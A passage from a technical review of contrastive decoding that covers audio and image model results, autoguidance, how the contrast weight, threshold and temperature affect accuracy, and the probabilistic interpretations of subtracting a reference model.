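| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAU | 62.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
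| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAR | 48.1 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 |

Subtracting a reference with the recording removed or noise added to it worked best overall, but only Qwen2.5-Omni gained much. With these two references, DeSTA2.5-Audio improved by one to three points on SAKURA. Audio Flamingo 3 improved by two to three points on SAKURA but lost one to two points on MMAU. DoLa helped Qwen2.5-Omni but lowered every score of the other two models.

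To explain this, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers into four types. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the model in the table, GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other. The correction rate is the share of errors that became right answers, averaged over the no-audio and noisy-audio references. The last column shows how likely the first token of the base model's wrong answer was under the no-audio reference.

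| Type of error | Correction rate | Reference's probability for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that there is no recording | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Guesses or declines to answer | 34.2% | 0.61 |
| Gives a wrong answer with specific reasons | 22.8% | 0.40 |
| Gives a wrong answer without specific reasons | 19.1% | 0.16 |

The first two types made up 66% of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors but were rare in the other models. Wrong answers with reasons accounted for 80.5% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's errors, and wrong answers without reasons for 99.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's. Subtraction corrected these wrong answers at similarly low rates in all three models, between 17.6% and 23.7%.

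Without the recording, the reference model tends to hesitate or apologise. "Hmm" was among its ten most likely first tokens for more than 80% of questions, and "Sorry" for more than 20%. Qwen2.5-Omni often began its answers the same way even when it had the recording, so the subtraction penalised the openings that led to errors. Among errors where the model had claimed there was no recording, 56.0% became correct if the subtraction changed the first token, compared with 10.5% if it didn't. Wrong answers that gave reasons were corrected at nearly the same rate whether or not the first token changed (23.6% and 22.6%), since those answers go wrong later.

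The largest gain was on SAKURA's questions about emotion, where removing the recording from the reference raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 22.6% to 52.0%. Four-fifths of its errors there were guesses, refusals or denials that a recording existed. A model with this problem may not need subtraction, because banning a few opening phrases or telling the model that a recording is attached might correct many of the same errors with a single run. Lin and colleagues compared subtraction only with greedy decoding, so their results don't show how much these fixes would achieve.

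The effect of subtraction depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as its mix of errors, because subtraction also spoils some right answers. Audio Flamingo 3 lost 6.2% of its right answers and corrected about 17.6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the gains and losses cancel out for a model that already answers 74% of questions correctly, which is about where Audio Flamingo 3 started on SAKURA and MMAU. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over several tasks.

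Lin and colleagues recommend classifying a model's errors on a small sample before adding a second run at every token. This is sensible, although anyone with such a sample could also test the subtraction on it.

### Matching defects in image generation

The best-controlled evidence that the two models' defects have to match comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) combined the predictions of a good and a bad model at each step, using the same arithmetic as contrastive decoding, and called this autoguidance. The bad model gets the same description of the picture as the good one, unlike the reference in classifier-free guidance.

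They first deliberately damaged a working model and checked whether autoguidance could repair it. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The undamaged model scored 2.56.

| Damage to the main model | Damage to the reference | Main model alone | With autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% more input noise | 20% more input noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
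| Dropout | Input noise | 4.98 | No improvement |
| Input noise | Dropout | 3.96 | No improvement |

Autoguidance restored the original quality almost exactly when both models had the same kind of damage. When the kinds of damage differed, switching autoguidance off worked best, even though the reference was still worse than the main model.

An undamaged model has no added noise or dropout, but it always has somewhat too little capacity and training. Karras and colleagues therefore used a smaller model with a sixteenth of the training as the reference, which improved FID from 2.56 to 1.34. Reducing only the reference's training gave an FID of 1.51, while reducing only its size gave 2.13. Less training thus mattered more than smaller size, as in the synthetic-text study.

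Several other ways of making a bad reference model failed, including artificially damaging the main model and training the reference on less data. Even when the main model had been quantized, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely, a more heavily quantized copy did not help. Karras and colleagues also note that two separately trained models differ in random ways, so the reference has to be bad enough for the defects it shares with the main model to outweigh these random differences.

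These results cast doubt on the method in *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025), which saves compute by switching on dropout in the main model to get the bad prediction. Dropout is meant to make the model's existing errors larger without changing their direction. It was also the least effective reference for synthetic text.

A mismatch between the reference's defects and the model's is a plausible explanation for some failures of Visual Contrastive Decoding, such as the miscounted fruits, where adding noise didn't reproduce the model's original mistake. However, findings from image generation may not carry over to text, and FID doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

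### Diffusion models that write text

Some newer language models also work by diffusion, turning noise into a whole passage at once, and finding a usable checkpoint for them is harder. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small diffusion language models, ELF-B and FLM-B, and used earlier checkpoints of each model as its references. Early in training, both models kept repeating the same phrases. The variety of their words then rose steeply, and the text gradually improved afterward. Only checkpoints from before the rise worked as references, while later ones caused the guided text to collapse.

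This seems to contradict the rule, because a later checkpoint resembles the finished model more closely and should share more of its errors. Dilip and colleagues suggest that autoguidance works here by steering the text away from repetition, a fault that only the very early checkpoints show strongly. Moving away from later checkpoints may even reduce variety, if they write more varied but messier text than the finished model.

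The finding shouldn't be applied to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. LLaMA-7B's 10% checkpoint, already trained on 130 billion tokens, was a good reference for GSM8K. The requirements are looser for image models too. According to Dilip and colleagues, a checkpoint from step 30,000 gives reasonable guidance to an image model trained for 100,000 steps.

Their own method replaces the checkpoint with a probe, a small network that predicts the finished text from the base model's early layers. For ELF-L, a larger version of ELF, the probe reduced perplexity from about 37 to 23 without changing the variety of words. A separately trained one-layer model could barely guide ELF-B, while a probe attached after ELF-B's first layer worked much better. Both predictors are weak, but the probe starts from the base model's intermediate results, which probably makes its errors more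 similar to the base model's.

Early layers can therefore supply a useful reference, even though *PruneCD* found their predictions to be flat. DoLa gets predictions from early layers by using an output step that the model learned for its last layer, while Dilip and colleagues train a probe to make predictions from an early layer.

### Vocabulary, memory and time

The need for a shared vocabulary limits which models can be paired. GPT-J and GPT-2 could be paired because they share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. For many pairs of models from different developers, a program would first have to match the tokens, which can introduce errors, as in Khan and Wester's test. Running the base model twice avoids this problem and the need to store a second set of weights, although the second run still needs memory for its intermediate results.

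Running a reference model can add much more time than its size suggests. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that a small reference adds 3.25% to the arithmetic operations. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured time in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 7.0 milliseconds per step, and its 1-billion-parameter reference added 3.8. For Qwen3 models with 8 and 1.7 billion parameters, the times were 8.5 and 6.5 milliseconds. A small model does less work in each layer, but its layers still have to run one after another. The Llama model generated text about 1.3 times as fast without the reference.

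Speculative decoding can recover some of this time. A fast program drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run, which takes much less time than producing them one by one. The program keeps the tokens before the first rejected one, which it replaces. If done correctly, this leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

Two earlier methods for speeding up contrastive decoding draft tokens with the reference, since it has to run anyway. Liu and colleagues draft with a much smaller network trained to imitate the base model, and run the reference only to check the drafts. The smaller network's drafts are worse. On MMLU questions with the Llama pair, an average of 1.4 out of five drafted tokens passed the check, compared with 2.5 for drafts by the reference. But each drafted token takes 0.6 milliseconds instead of 3.5 or more.

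Across three pairs of models and two contrast weights, this method made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average. Drafting with the reference gave average speedups of 1.05 to 1.54 times, and for Qwen3 at α = 0.5 it was sometimes slower than no drafting. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, the speedups were closer, at about 2.0 times for the new method and 1.7 to 1.9 times for the other two.

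The drafting network that speeds up contrastive decoding also speeds up ordinary decoding, so contrastive decoding remains slower. When both used the same drafting network, the Llama model without a reference was about 1.5 times as fast as the contrastive version on GSM8K and 1.3 times as fast on MMLU.

The reference also has little effect at many steps. Liu and colleagues found that the two models' probabilities for contrastive decoding's top-ranked token were within a factor of 2.7 of each other at 81% of steps. Running the reference only at selected steps could save time, but the program has to choose those steps before it knows what the reference would predict. The audio method that chose steps based on the base model's uncertainty lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMAR from 45.1% to 39.8%, though its "Ignore Audio" instruction may have caused the drop.

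## How much depends on the weight and the threshold?

A well-chosen reference still hurts performance at the wrong weight. The small model that improved LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K at α = 0.5 lowered it from 51.0% to 44.6% at α = 1. The plausibility threshold matters much less at weights this low than at high ones, where it is essential. Changing the third setting, the reference's temperature, is mostly equivalent to changing the weight.

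The table converts some published settings to one notation. The third column gives T = 1 + 1/α, the reference temperature that has the same effect under greedy decoding.

| Method | Contrast weight α | Equivalent T | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Lewis, reasoning | 0.5 | 3 | β = 0.1 |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding and similar image methods | usually 1 | 2 | β = 0.1 |
| DExperts without the expert | 2 | 1.5 | Top tokens, up to 90% of the probability |
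| DoLa | infinite | 1 | β = 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues, OPT models | infinite | 1 | β = 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2 models | beyond infinite | 0.5 | β = 0.1 |

Almost all of these papers use the same threshold, but they disagree widely about the weight.

### The contrast weight

When the weight α is 0, the reference model has no effect, and when α is very high, the choice of token depends only on the threshold and the ratio between the two models' probabilities. O'Brien and Lewis tested weights in between by subtracting the same 1.5-billion-parameter model from four LLaMA models. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

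| Contrast weight | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (greedy decoding) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| α = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| α = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

Accuracy rises and then falls for every model, but only the largest ends up below greedy decoding. O'Brien and Lewis note that a high weight does more damage when the base model and the reference are further apart. This fits the margin rule, in which the correction is α times the difference between two logit gaps. Models that differ more tend to produce larger gaps, so the same α is a stronger intervention. (The 65B model's peak at 0.25 instead of 0.5 may be chance. Elsewhere the paper gives 14.3 instead of 13.6 for the 7B model at α = 0.5, so differences of under a point mean little.)

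The best weight also depends on the task. When LLaMA-65B ranked given answers, going from α = 0.5 to α = 1 raised its accuracy on HellaSwag from 87.4% to 88.0%, but lowered it on the easier part of ARC from 79.0% to 76.9%. Over all eight ranking tests, the average was 72.4% without subtraction, 73.5% at α = 0.5 and 73.1% at α = 1. (The paper prints 74.9 and 74.5 for the last two, but its individual scores don't average to that.)

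Chen and colleagues tested a larger increase with their benchmark CONCOR, in which a model picks which one of five objects is visible. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, which was 71.1% with ordinary sampling.

| Method | Cases where subtraction favours the true object | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
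| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A larger weight makes each correction bigger but can't reverse its direction, so it helps the two methods that nearly always push towards the true object and hurts the two that often push the wrong way.

The effect of raising α also depends on how far the subtraction shifts the margin. Among the answers that Self-Introspective Decoding spoiled at α = 1, the average shift towards the false object was 2.28. If the true object starts with a lead of 3, a shift of that size leaves it 0.72 ahead at α = 1 but 3.84 behind at α = 3, where the shift is three times as large. The corresponding shift for Instruction Contrastive Decoding was only 0.35, which would leave the true object 1.95 ahead even at α = 3.

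This reference's helpful pushes are also small, averaging 0.64 among the answers it corrected. With an average push, a true object that starts 1.5 behind is still behind at α = 1 but 0.42 ahead at α = 3. A large weight can therefore help when the reference is weak but reliable, though the same weight would be dangerous with a strong but erratic one.

Some of the improvement may again come from sampling becoming less random. Even with a reference that gives all five letters the same logit, a true object whose logit is 2 higher than a false one's would lose to it only 0.03% of the time at α = 3, compared with 2% at α = 1. Reduced randomness can't easily explain why the other two methods got worse. The test covers one model and only two weights above zero, so it doesn't show which weight is best for any of the methods.

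### The plausibility threshold

When the threshold β is 0, every token remains a candidate. When it is 1, only the base model's top token remains, so the result is the same as greedy decoding without subtraction. Removing the threshold ruined the text in the 2022 tests, but O'Brien and Lewis found their results "fairly insensitive" to it at contrast weights below 1.

The formula explains the difference. Take a token exactly at the cut-off, with β times the top token's base probability. Under greedy decoding, it overtakes the top token only if its ratio of base to reference probability is more than

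β^(−1/α)

times the top token's ratio. The table gives this factor for two thresholds.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 4.6 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 only admits tokens that need a ratio at least 100 times the top token's to win. Few tokens, sensible or not, will have a ratio that high, so the threshold hardly matters. Under the pure log-ratio, a token can win with any ratio higher than the top token's, so only the threshold keeps out improbable tokens.

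The weight and threshold matter more under sampling than under greedy decoding, because sampling can pick a bad token even when it isn't the most likely one. The threshold also affects sampling when there is no subtraction, so in many of the image results its effect is confounded with that of the subtraction.

Li and colleagues report that β = 0.1 worked across all three of their text domains. But in the audits of fine-tuned models, the same value hid facts that an auditor wanted to find in the larger Qwen model.

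### The temperature of the reference

A very high temperature makes the reference's probabilities almost equal, so subtracting them has almost no effect. With beam search, the result is the repetitive text that the base model produces by itself. At a very low temperature, the reference's logits outweigh the base model's, and the program picks the token to which the reference gives the lowest probability among those that pass the threshold.

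Li and colleagues point out that if the reference only counts the word sequences in the text so far, a very low temperature turns the subtraction into a ban on repeated sequences, which is a common rule in text generation.

Their ablation measured diversity and MAUVE at a range of temperatures. The recommended range is 0.5 to 1.5 in the paper's text but 0.5 to 1.0 in the figure caption. Even T = 1.5, the mildest of these settings, corresponds to α = 2, twice the weight at which LLaMA-65B's performance on mathematics fell below its performance with greedy decoding.

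The two results don't conflict, because the tasks are so different. A story has many acceptable next words, so penalizing the ones the small model rates most likely usually leaves a good alternative. A step in a calculation may have only one right continuation, and the small model will often give it a high probability too. The thresholds are the same, so they can't explain the difference in results. But the models and search methods also differ, and no one has varied the task alone over this whole range.

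### Weights that change at every step

Since the two models differ more at some tokens than at others, a single weight is unlikely to suit all of them. In DeCoRe, which switches off the attention heads that copy from earlier text, Gema and colleagues set α equal to the entropy of the base model's prediction:

α = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all tokens. For the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 from the first section's example, α is 0.90, which is above the value of about 0.55 at which B overtakes A. For a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, α is only 0.11. For 50 equally likely tokens, α is 3.9.

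Gema and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed weight on two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. All scores are percentages.

| Test | 8B: greedy | 8B: fixed α | 8B: entropy | 70B: greedy | 70B: fixed α | 70B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (unusual endings to known phrases) | 65.9 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| NQ-Swap (altered documents) | 60.6 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
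| MuSiQue (several documents, written reasoning) | 69.8 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 70.2 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 56.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The entropy rule clearly beats the fixed weight on MemoTrap and, for the smaller model, on NQ-Swap and MuSiQue. Elsewhere the two are within a point of each other. The gains could come from adapting the weight or just from subtracting more strongly on average. Testing this would require comparing the rule with a fixed weight equal to the rule's average.

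Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, compare the two models' confidence instead. They give each model a score E and use

new logit = 2w × base logit − (1 − w) × reference logit, with w = E_base / (E_base + E_ref)

If the base model scores 30 and the reference scores 20, w is 0.6 and the coefficients are 1.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Equal scores give α = 1, and a base score of 20 with a reference score of 30 gives α = 3. The program subtracts more when the reference has the higher score.

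The score has two parts. One is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the vocabulary, and the other is the sum of the logits that the model gave to the tokens already written. (A discount can reduce the influence of older tokens, but in most settings the best results came without one.)

This is a doubtful measure of confidence. Adding 10 to every reference logit leaves the reference's probabilities unchanged but raises its score from 20 to 30, even without any history. In the example, this would double α from 0.5 to 1. Lee and colleagues also prove that the score includes the entropy of the prediction, so greater uncertainty raises the score if the average logit stays the same.

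Including past steps in the score makes the weight less adaptive than it looks. After 100 tokens, the current step contributes only about 1% of an undiscounted score, so the weight barely changes from one token to the next. If such a weight works well, a suitable constant might work about as well.

The results don't rule this out. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, with Llama 3.2 models of 3 and 1 billion parameters, MC1 was 36.8% with greedy decoding, 44.4% with standard contrastive decoding and 50.1% with the new method. With Llama-2-13B-Chat and its 7B version, MC1 was 37.8% with greedy decoding, 28.2% with contrastive decoding and 38.0% with the new method. Nearly all of the new method's advantage over contrastive decoding on this pair came from contrastive decoding's poor result, which Lee and colleagues had copied from an earlier paper. They didn't test a range of fixed weights on either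 pair.

They also extended the method to three models and 11 reasoning tests with 200 questions each. Average accuracy rose from 45.1% with fixed weights to 48.8%, but they still chose a scaling factor between 2 and 3.

Neither uncertainty nor disagreement is enough to determine whether the reference is wrong. This is also why AdaCAD and CoCoA made correct answers wrong when a document only confirmed what the model knew. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting the weight to the direction and size of the correction, but calculating their margin requires knowing which object is really in the picture. A program would have to estimate that, and an accurate estimate would already largely answer the question.

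### Settings don't transfer reliably

The same α can have very different effects on two versions of one model, so a weight that is too high for one may be too low for the other. In CONCOR, Self-Introspective Decoding moved the average margin by 1.28 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 4.15 on the 13-billion-parameter version. It favoured the true object in 74.7% of cases on the smaller model and 97.0% on the larger one. Instruction Contrastive Decoding was weaker on the larger model, with an average margin of 0.12 compared with 0.39 on the smaller one.

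*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applies contrastive decoding to models that grade summaries, gives the most extreme example. It searches 24 combinations of a scaling constant and a temperature separately for each pair of models and each range of grades. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 3-billion-parameter reference, the chosen constant was 1.0 for grades from 2 to 6 and 0.01 for grades from 3 to 7, though the task was otherwise the same. Either the best setting really is this unstable, or many settings score about equally and the choice among them is due to chance. In both cases, we can infer little about one range from a value tuned on another.

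Results are better when the reference differs only in lacking the system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) subtracted such a reference to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow its system prompt more closely. They tried every weight from α = 0 to α = 1 in steps of 0.1, with β = 0.1, and then repeated the sweep after training the model further to obey system prompts. The table shows the share of tests passed, with the best weight in brackets.

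| Test | Original: α = 0 | α = 0.5 | Best | Trained further: α = 0 | α = 0.5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 (0.6) | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 (1.0) |
| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 54.4 | 57.7 (0.7) | 66.5 | 66.1 | 68.2 (0.3) |
| TensorTrust (guarding an access code) | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 (1.0) | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.7 (0.2) |
| System-IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.6 | 75.5 | 77.2 (0.9) | 84.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 (0.5) |

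For the original model, α = 0.5 gives most of the benefit on three of the four tests, so careful tuning is hardly necessary. The best weight differs between tests, but the confidence intervals extend 3 to 6 points either way, so those differences may not be real. On a fifth test, about following rules under pressure, no weight helps much.

The table also shows that choosing a weight on the test itself can inflate a result. For the original model, the average gain is 7.7 points at α = 0.5 and 9.4 with the best weight for each test. For the model with further training, the average gain rises from 0.6 to 1.8 points, so choosing the weights afterwards triples the apparent gain. Mu and colleagues use the strongest configuration of subtraction for each test when they compare it with other methods.

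O'Brien and Lewis don't mention separate data for tuning either. They used α = 0.5 for most experiments, including those where it hurt performance, which limits the problem. But their claim that LLaMA-65B outperformed LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K depends on the 57.7% it scored at α = 0.25. At α = 0.5, it scored 56.8%, the same as LLaMA 2 and slightly below GPT-3.5's 57.1%.

### When every method gets its best setting

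A fairer comparison also tunes the competing methods. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 methods on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, using each method's best setting for each dataset. For contrastive decoding, the study tried five strengths.

| Test | Greedy | Contrastive decoding | Beam search | Sampling at a tuned temperature |
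|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, StrategyQA | 60.8 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, German to English | 28.8 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, stories (MAUVE) | 13.1 | 73.3 | 17.5 | 90.6 |
| Chat version, GSM8K | 24.8 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chat version, facts in biographies (FActScore) | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| Chat version, everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 77.8 |

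Contrastive decoding had the highest score of all 14 methods on AlpacaEval. On the 11 Llama-2-7B tests that didn't involve free writing, it beat greedy decoding on seven and lost on four, even though its results used the best of five settings and greedy decoding has none to tune. Beam search matched it on GSM8K without a second model, and ordinary sampling did much better on stories.

Shi and colleagues found that some decoding methods lost their advantage with one fixed setting for all datasets. They also found that the choice of method mattered less for the chat model, whose next-token predictions are more certain. On GSM8K, their average entropy was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the model without chat training. DeCoRe sets α to the entropy, so its average α would be only 0.27 for the chat model. A plausibility threshold would also leave fewer tokens whose ranking the subtraction could change.

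## What distribution does subtraction produce?

For a single token, the answer is exact. Contrastive decoding at weight α gives each next token a probability proportional to

p_base × (p_base / p_ref)^α

One can read this product as Bayes' rule, as a model of communication or as the solution to a reward problem, and each reading assumes something different about the reference. The readings also apply to whole texts, but applying the formula one token at a time doesn't produce the distribution it defines over whole texts. The closest measurements so far suggest that this difference changes which texts are likely but has little effect on their average quality.

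### The ratio as a classifier

Suppose the base model sees a prompt c and the reference is the same model without it. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | text) = p(c) × p(text | c) / p(text)

Since p(c) is the same for every text, the ratio p_base / p_ref is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the text. The product is then the base model's distribution with more weight on texts from which one could guess the prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* to bring the image technique to language models. The technique is called "classifier-free" because two runs of one model replace a separately trained classifier.

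The argument assumes that the unprompted run gives the true average over all possible prompts. A smaller model or a run with a noisy picture does not give that average. In those cases, the ratio gives only the odds that the base model wrote a given text, if a coin toss decided which of the two models would write it.

With a toxic reference, the same rule gives p_base / p_ref = p(toxic) / p(toxic | text). Subtraction therefore divides by the probability that a text is toxic rather than multiplying by the probability that it is harmless. If one continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic and another has a 0.01% chance, multiplying by the probability of being harmless would barely distinguish them (99% and 99.99%), but subtraction at α = 1 favours the second by a factor of 100. Subtraction thus strongly favours text that is less like toxic comments even when the alternatives are almost certainly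 harmless, which may be part of the reason why subtracting only the toxic model made DExperts' text stranger.

### The reference as a listener

Li and colleagues justify their 2022 method with an idea from pragmatics, the study of how people use language. A good speaker says things that are true, fluent and relevant, but also tells the listener something new. In this analogy, the base model is the speaker and the reference model is a listener who knows less. A word to which the reference model assigns high probability would tell this listener little, so the subtraction penalizes it.

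In their example, the base model gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. It also gives considerable probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text. The small model predicts these repetitions easily, so subtracting it favours "1961".

This reading assumes that unpredictable words are informative, but nonsense is unpredictable too. The speaker's concern for quality has to exclude nonsense, through either the extra copy of the base model in the common formula or the plausibility threshold. The reading also doesn't determine how large α should be, and it doesn't suit every reference model, since one trained on toxic comments isn't a less informed listener.

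### The ratio as a reward

The third reading treats the log-ratio r = log(p_base / p_ref) as a reward. Let q be any distribution over texts, and choose it to maximise

J(q) = (average of r under q) − (1/α) × KL(q ‖ p_base)

KL(q ‖ p_base), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q / p_base) under q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so 1/α is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the base model.

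To solve this, define q* = p_base × e^(αr) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because e^(αr) = (p_base / p_ref)^α, this is the contrastive distribution. Substituting log p_base + αr = log q* + log Z into J gives

J(q) = (1/α) × log Z − (1/α) × KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. The contrastive distribution is therefore optimal for this objective.

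The table checks this on tokens A, B and C from the first section, at α = 1.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average log-ratio | Divergence from the base model | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Subtraction: 0.35, 0.61, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Always B: 0, 1, 0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | about −0.1 |

Always choosing B earns the largest reward but moves too far from the base model. As α grows, the penalty weight 1/α falls towards zero, and the objective approaches the pure log-ratio of the 2022 method. With the plausibility threshold, q may only use texts in which every token passes the filter, and the same derivation gives the same formula, restricted to those texts.

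The derivation shows what subtraction maximises, but it holds for any two models, so it can't establish that subtraction is a good idea. That requires a separate argument that the log-ratio measures something desirable.

The argument is strongest when the reference is the starting model, meaning the base model before preference training. This training also maximises a reward minus a penalty, of strength k, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum, the trained model's distribution is proportional to p_start × e^(reward/k), so the log-ratio of the trained model to the starting model equals the reward divided by k, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) extends the idea to any fine-tuned model by treating the log-ratio of that model to its starting model as the reward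 for which the fine-tuned model is optimal.

Subtracting the starting model at weight α then gives p_start × e^((1+α) × reward/k), which is the ideal result of training with the weaker penalty k/(1+α), or half the original penalty when α = 1. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to try different penalties without retraining the model.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* applies the same reading to 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Stronger subtraction steadily raised the log-ratio reward, as the theory predicts, but this is nearly automatic because subtraction favours exactly that quantity. Scores under a separate reward are better evidence. They stayed relatively high from the pure log-ratio down to about α = 1 and dropped sharply at lower weights. The paper attributes the drop to too much contrast, but in its notation those settings have the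 least contrast. Training larger models on the contrastive responses raised their scores by about 16.5% on average over the original models.

### Token by token is not text by text

So far, q could be a distribution over single tokens or over whole texts. In practice, the program applies the formula to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 each time. The texts generated this way don't follow the distribution that the formula defines over whole texts.

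An example with two-token texts shows why. The first token is a or b, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After a, both models give x 0.9 and y 0.1. After b, the base model gives the same probabilities, but the reference gives x and y 0.5 each. The table uses α = 1, so a text's score is p_base² / p_ref.

| Text | Base | Reference | Score | Whole-text distribution | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
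| a x | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 34% | 45% |
| a y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4% | 5% |
| b x | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 61% | 49% |
| b y | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

In the whole-text distribution, 62% of texts start with b (summing the rows before rounding). When the program chooses one token at a time, only 50% do, because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first token. The advantage of b appears only at the second step, when the program can no longer change the first token.

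The difference comes from the rescaling. After a, the scores of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. After b, they add up to 1.64, and dividing by that sum removes the advantage that b had earned. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the general relation:

whole-text probability = token-by-token probability × (product of the sums at every step) / Z

The two distributions agree only if that product is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a single model whose probabilities are raised to a power, which is equivalent to subtracting a reference that assigns every token the same probability. Applying the power token by token is the same as sampling at a lower temperature.

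*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains how lowering the temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts in this single-model case. Suppose token *a* has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one certain ending, while token *b* has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three equally likely endings. At α = 1, token-by-token sampling squares 0.4 and 0.6 and picks *a* 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead (0.4 for the one starting with *a* and 0.2 for each of the three starting with *b*) raises that to 57%. The whole-text rule favours a token that leads to a few very likely texts over one that leads to many unlikely ones.

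To sample from the whole-text distribution, a program would have to multiply each candidate token's score by a factor that accounts for everything that could follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives such a factor for the single-model case. For contrastive decoding, the factor is the sum of the scores of all possible continuations, which is 1 if the two models assign the same probabilities to everything that follows and greater than 1 otherwise. The whole-text distribution therefore favours openings after which the models' probabilities differ.

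This isn't always desirable. Adding the nonsense token D from the first section raises the sum of the scores at that step from 1.46 to 11.46. Without a threshold, the whole-text distribution would make any opening that leads to this step almost eight times as likely, just because D is available there. Token-by-token sampling might still pick D at that step, but it wouldn't make the opening more likely.

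Papers on contrastive decoding have often overlooked this difference. Sanchez and colleagues treat the token-by-token product as proportional to the whole-text formula, which leaves out the sums at each step. Li and colleagues define their goal for whole texts but say it is too hard to optimise directly. Their beam search adds up token scores without rescaling them, so it compares partial texts by the correct whole-text score so far. In the example above, it would find "b x". But it considers only a few candidates, and it looks for one high-scoring text instead of sampling from the distribution.

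### How much does the mismatch matter?

The mismatch can be large for individual texts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities from the two runs to find people who are both. They scored 200 completions by the token-by-token product and the whole-text product, and compared both scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gave after "My favorite physicist and author is".

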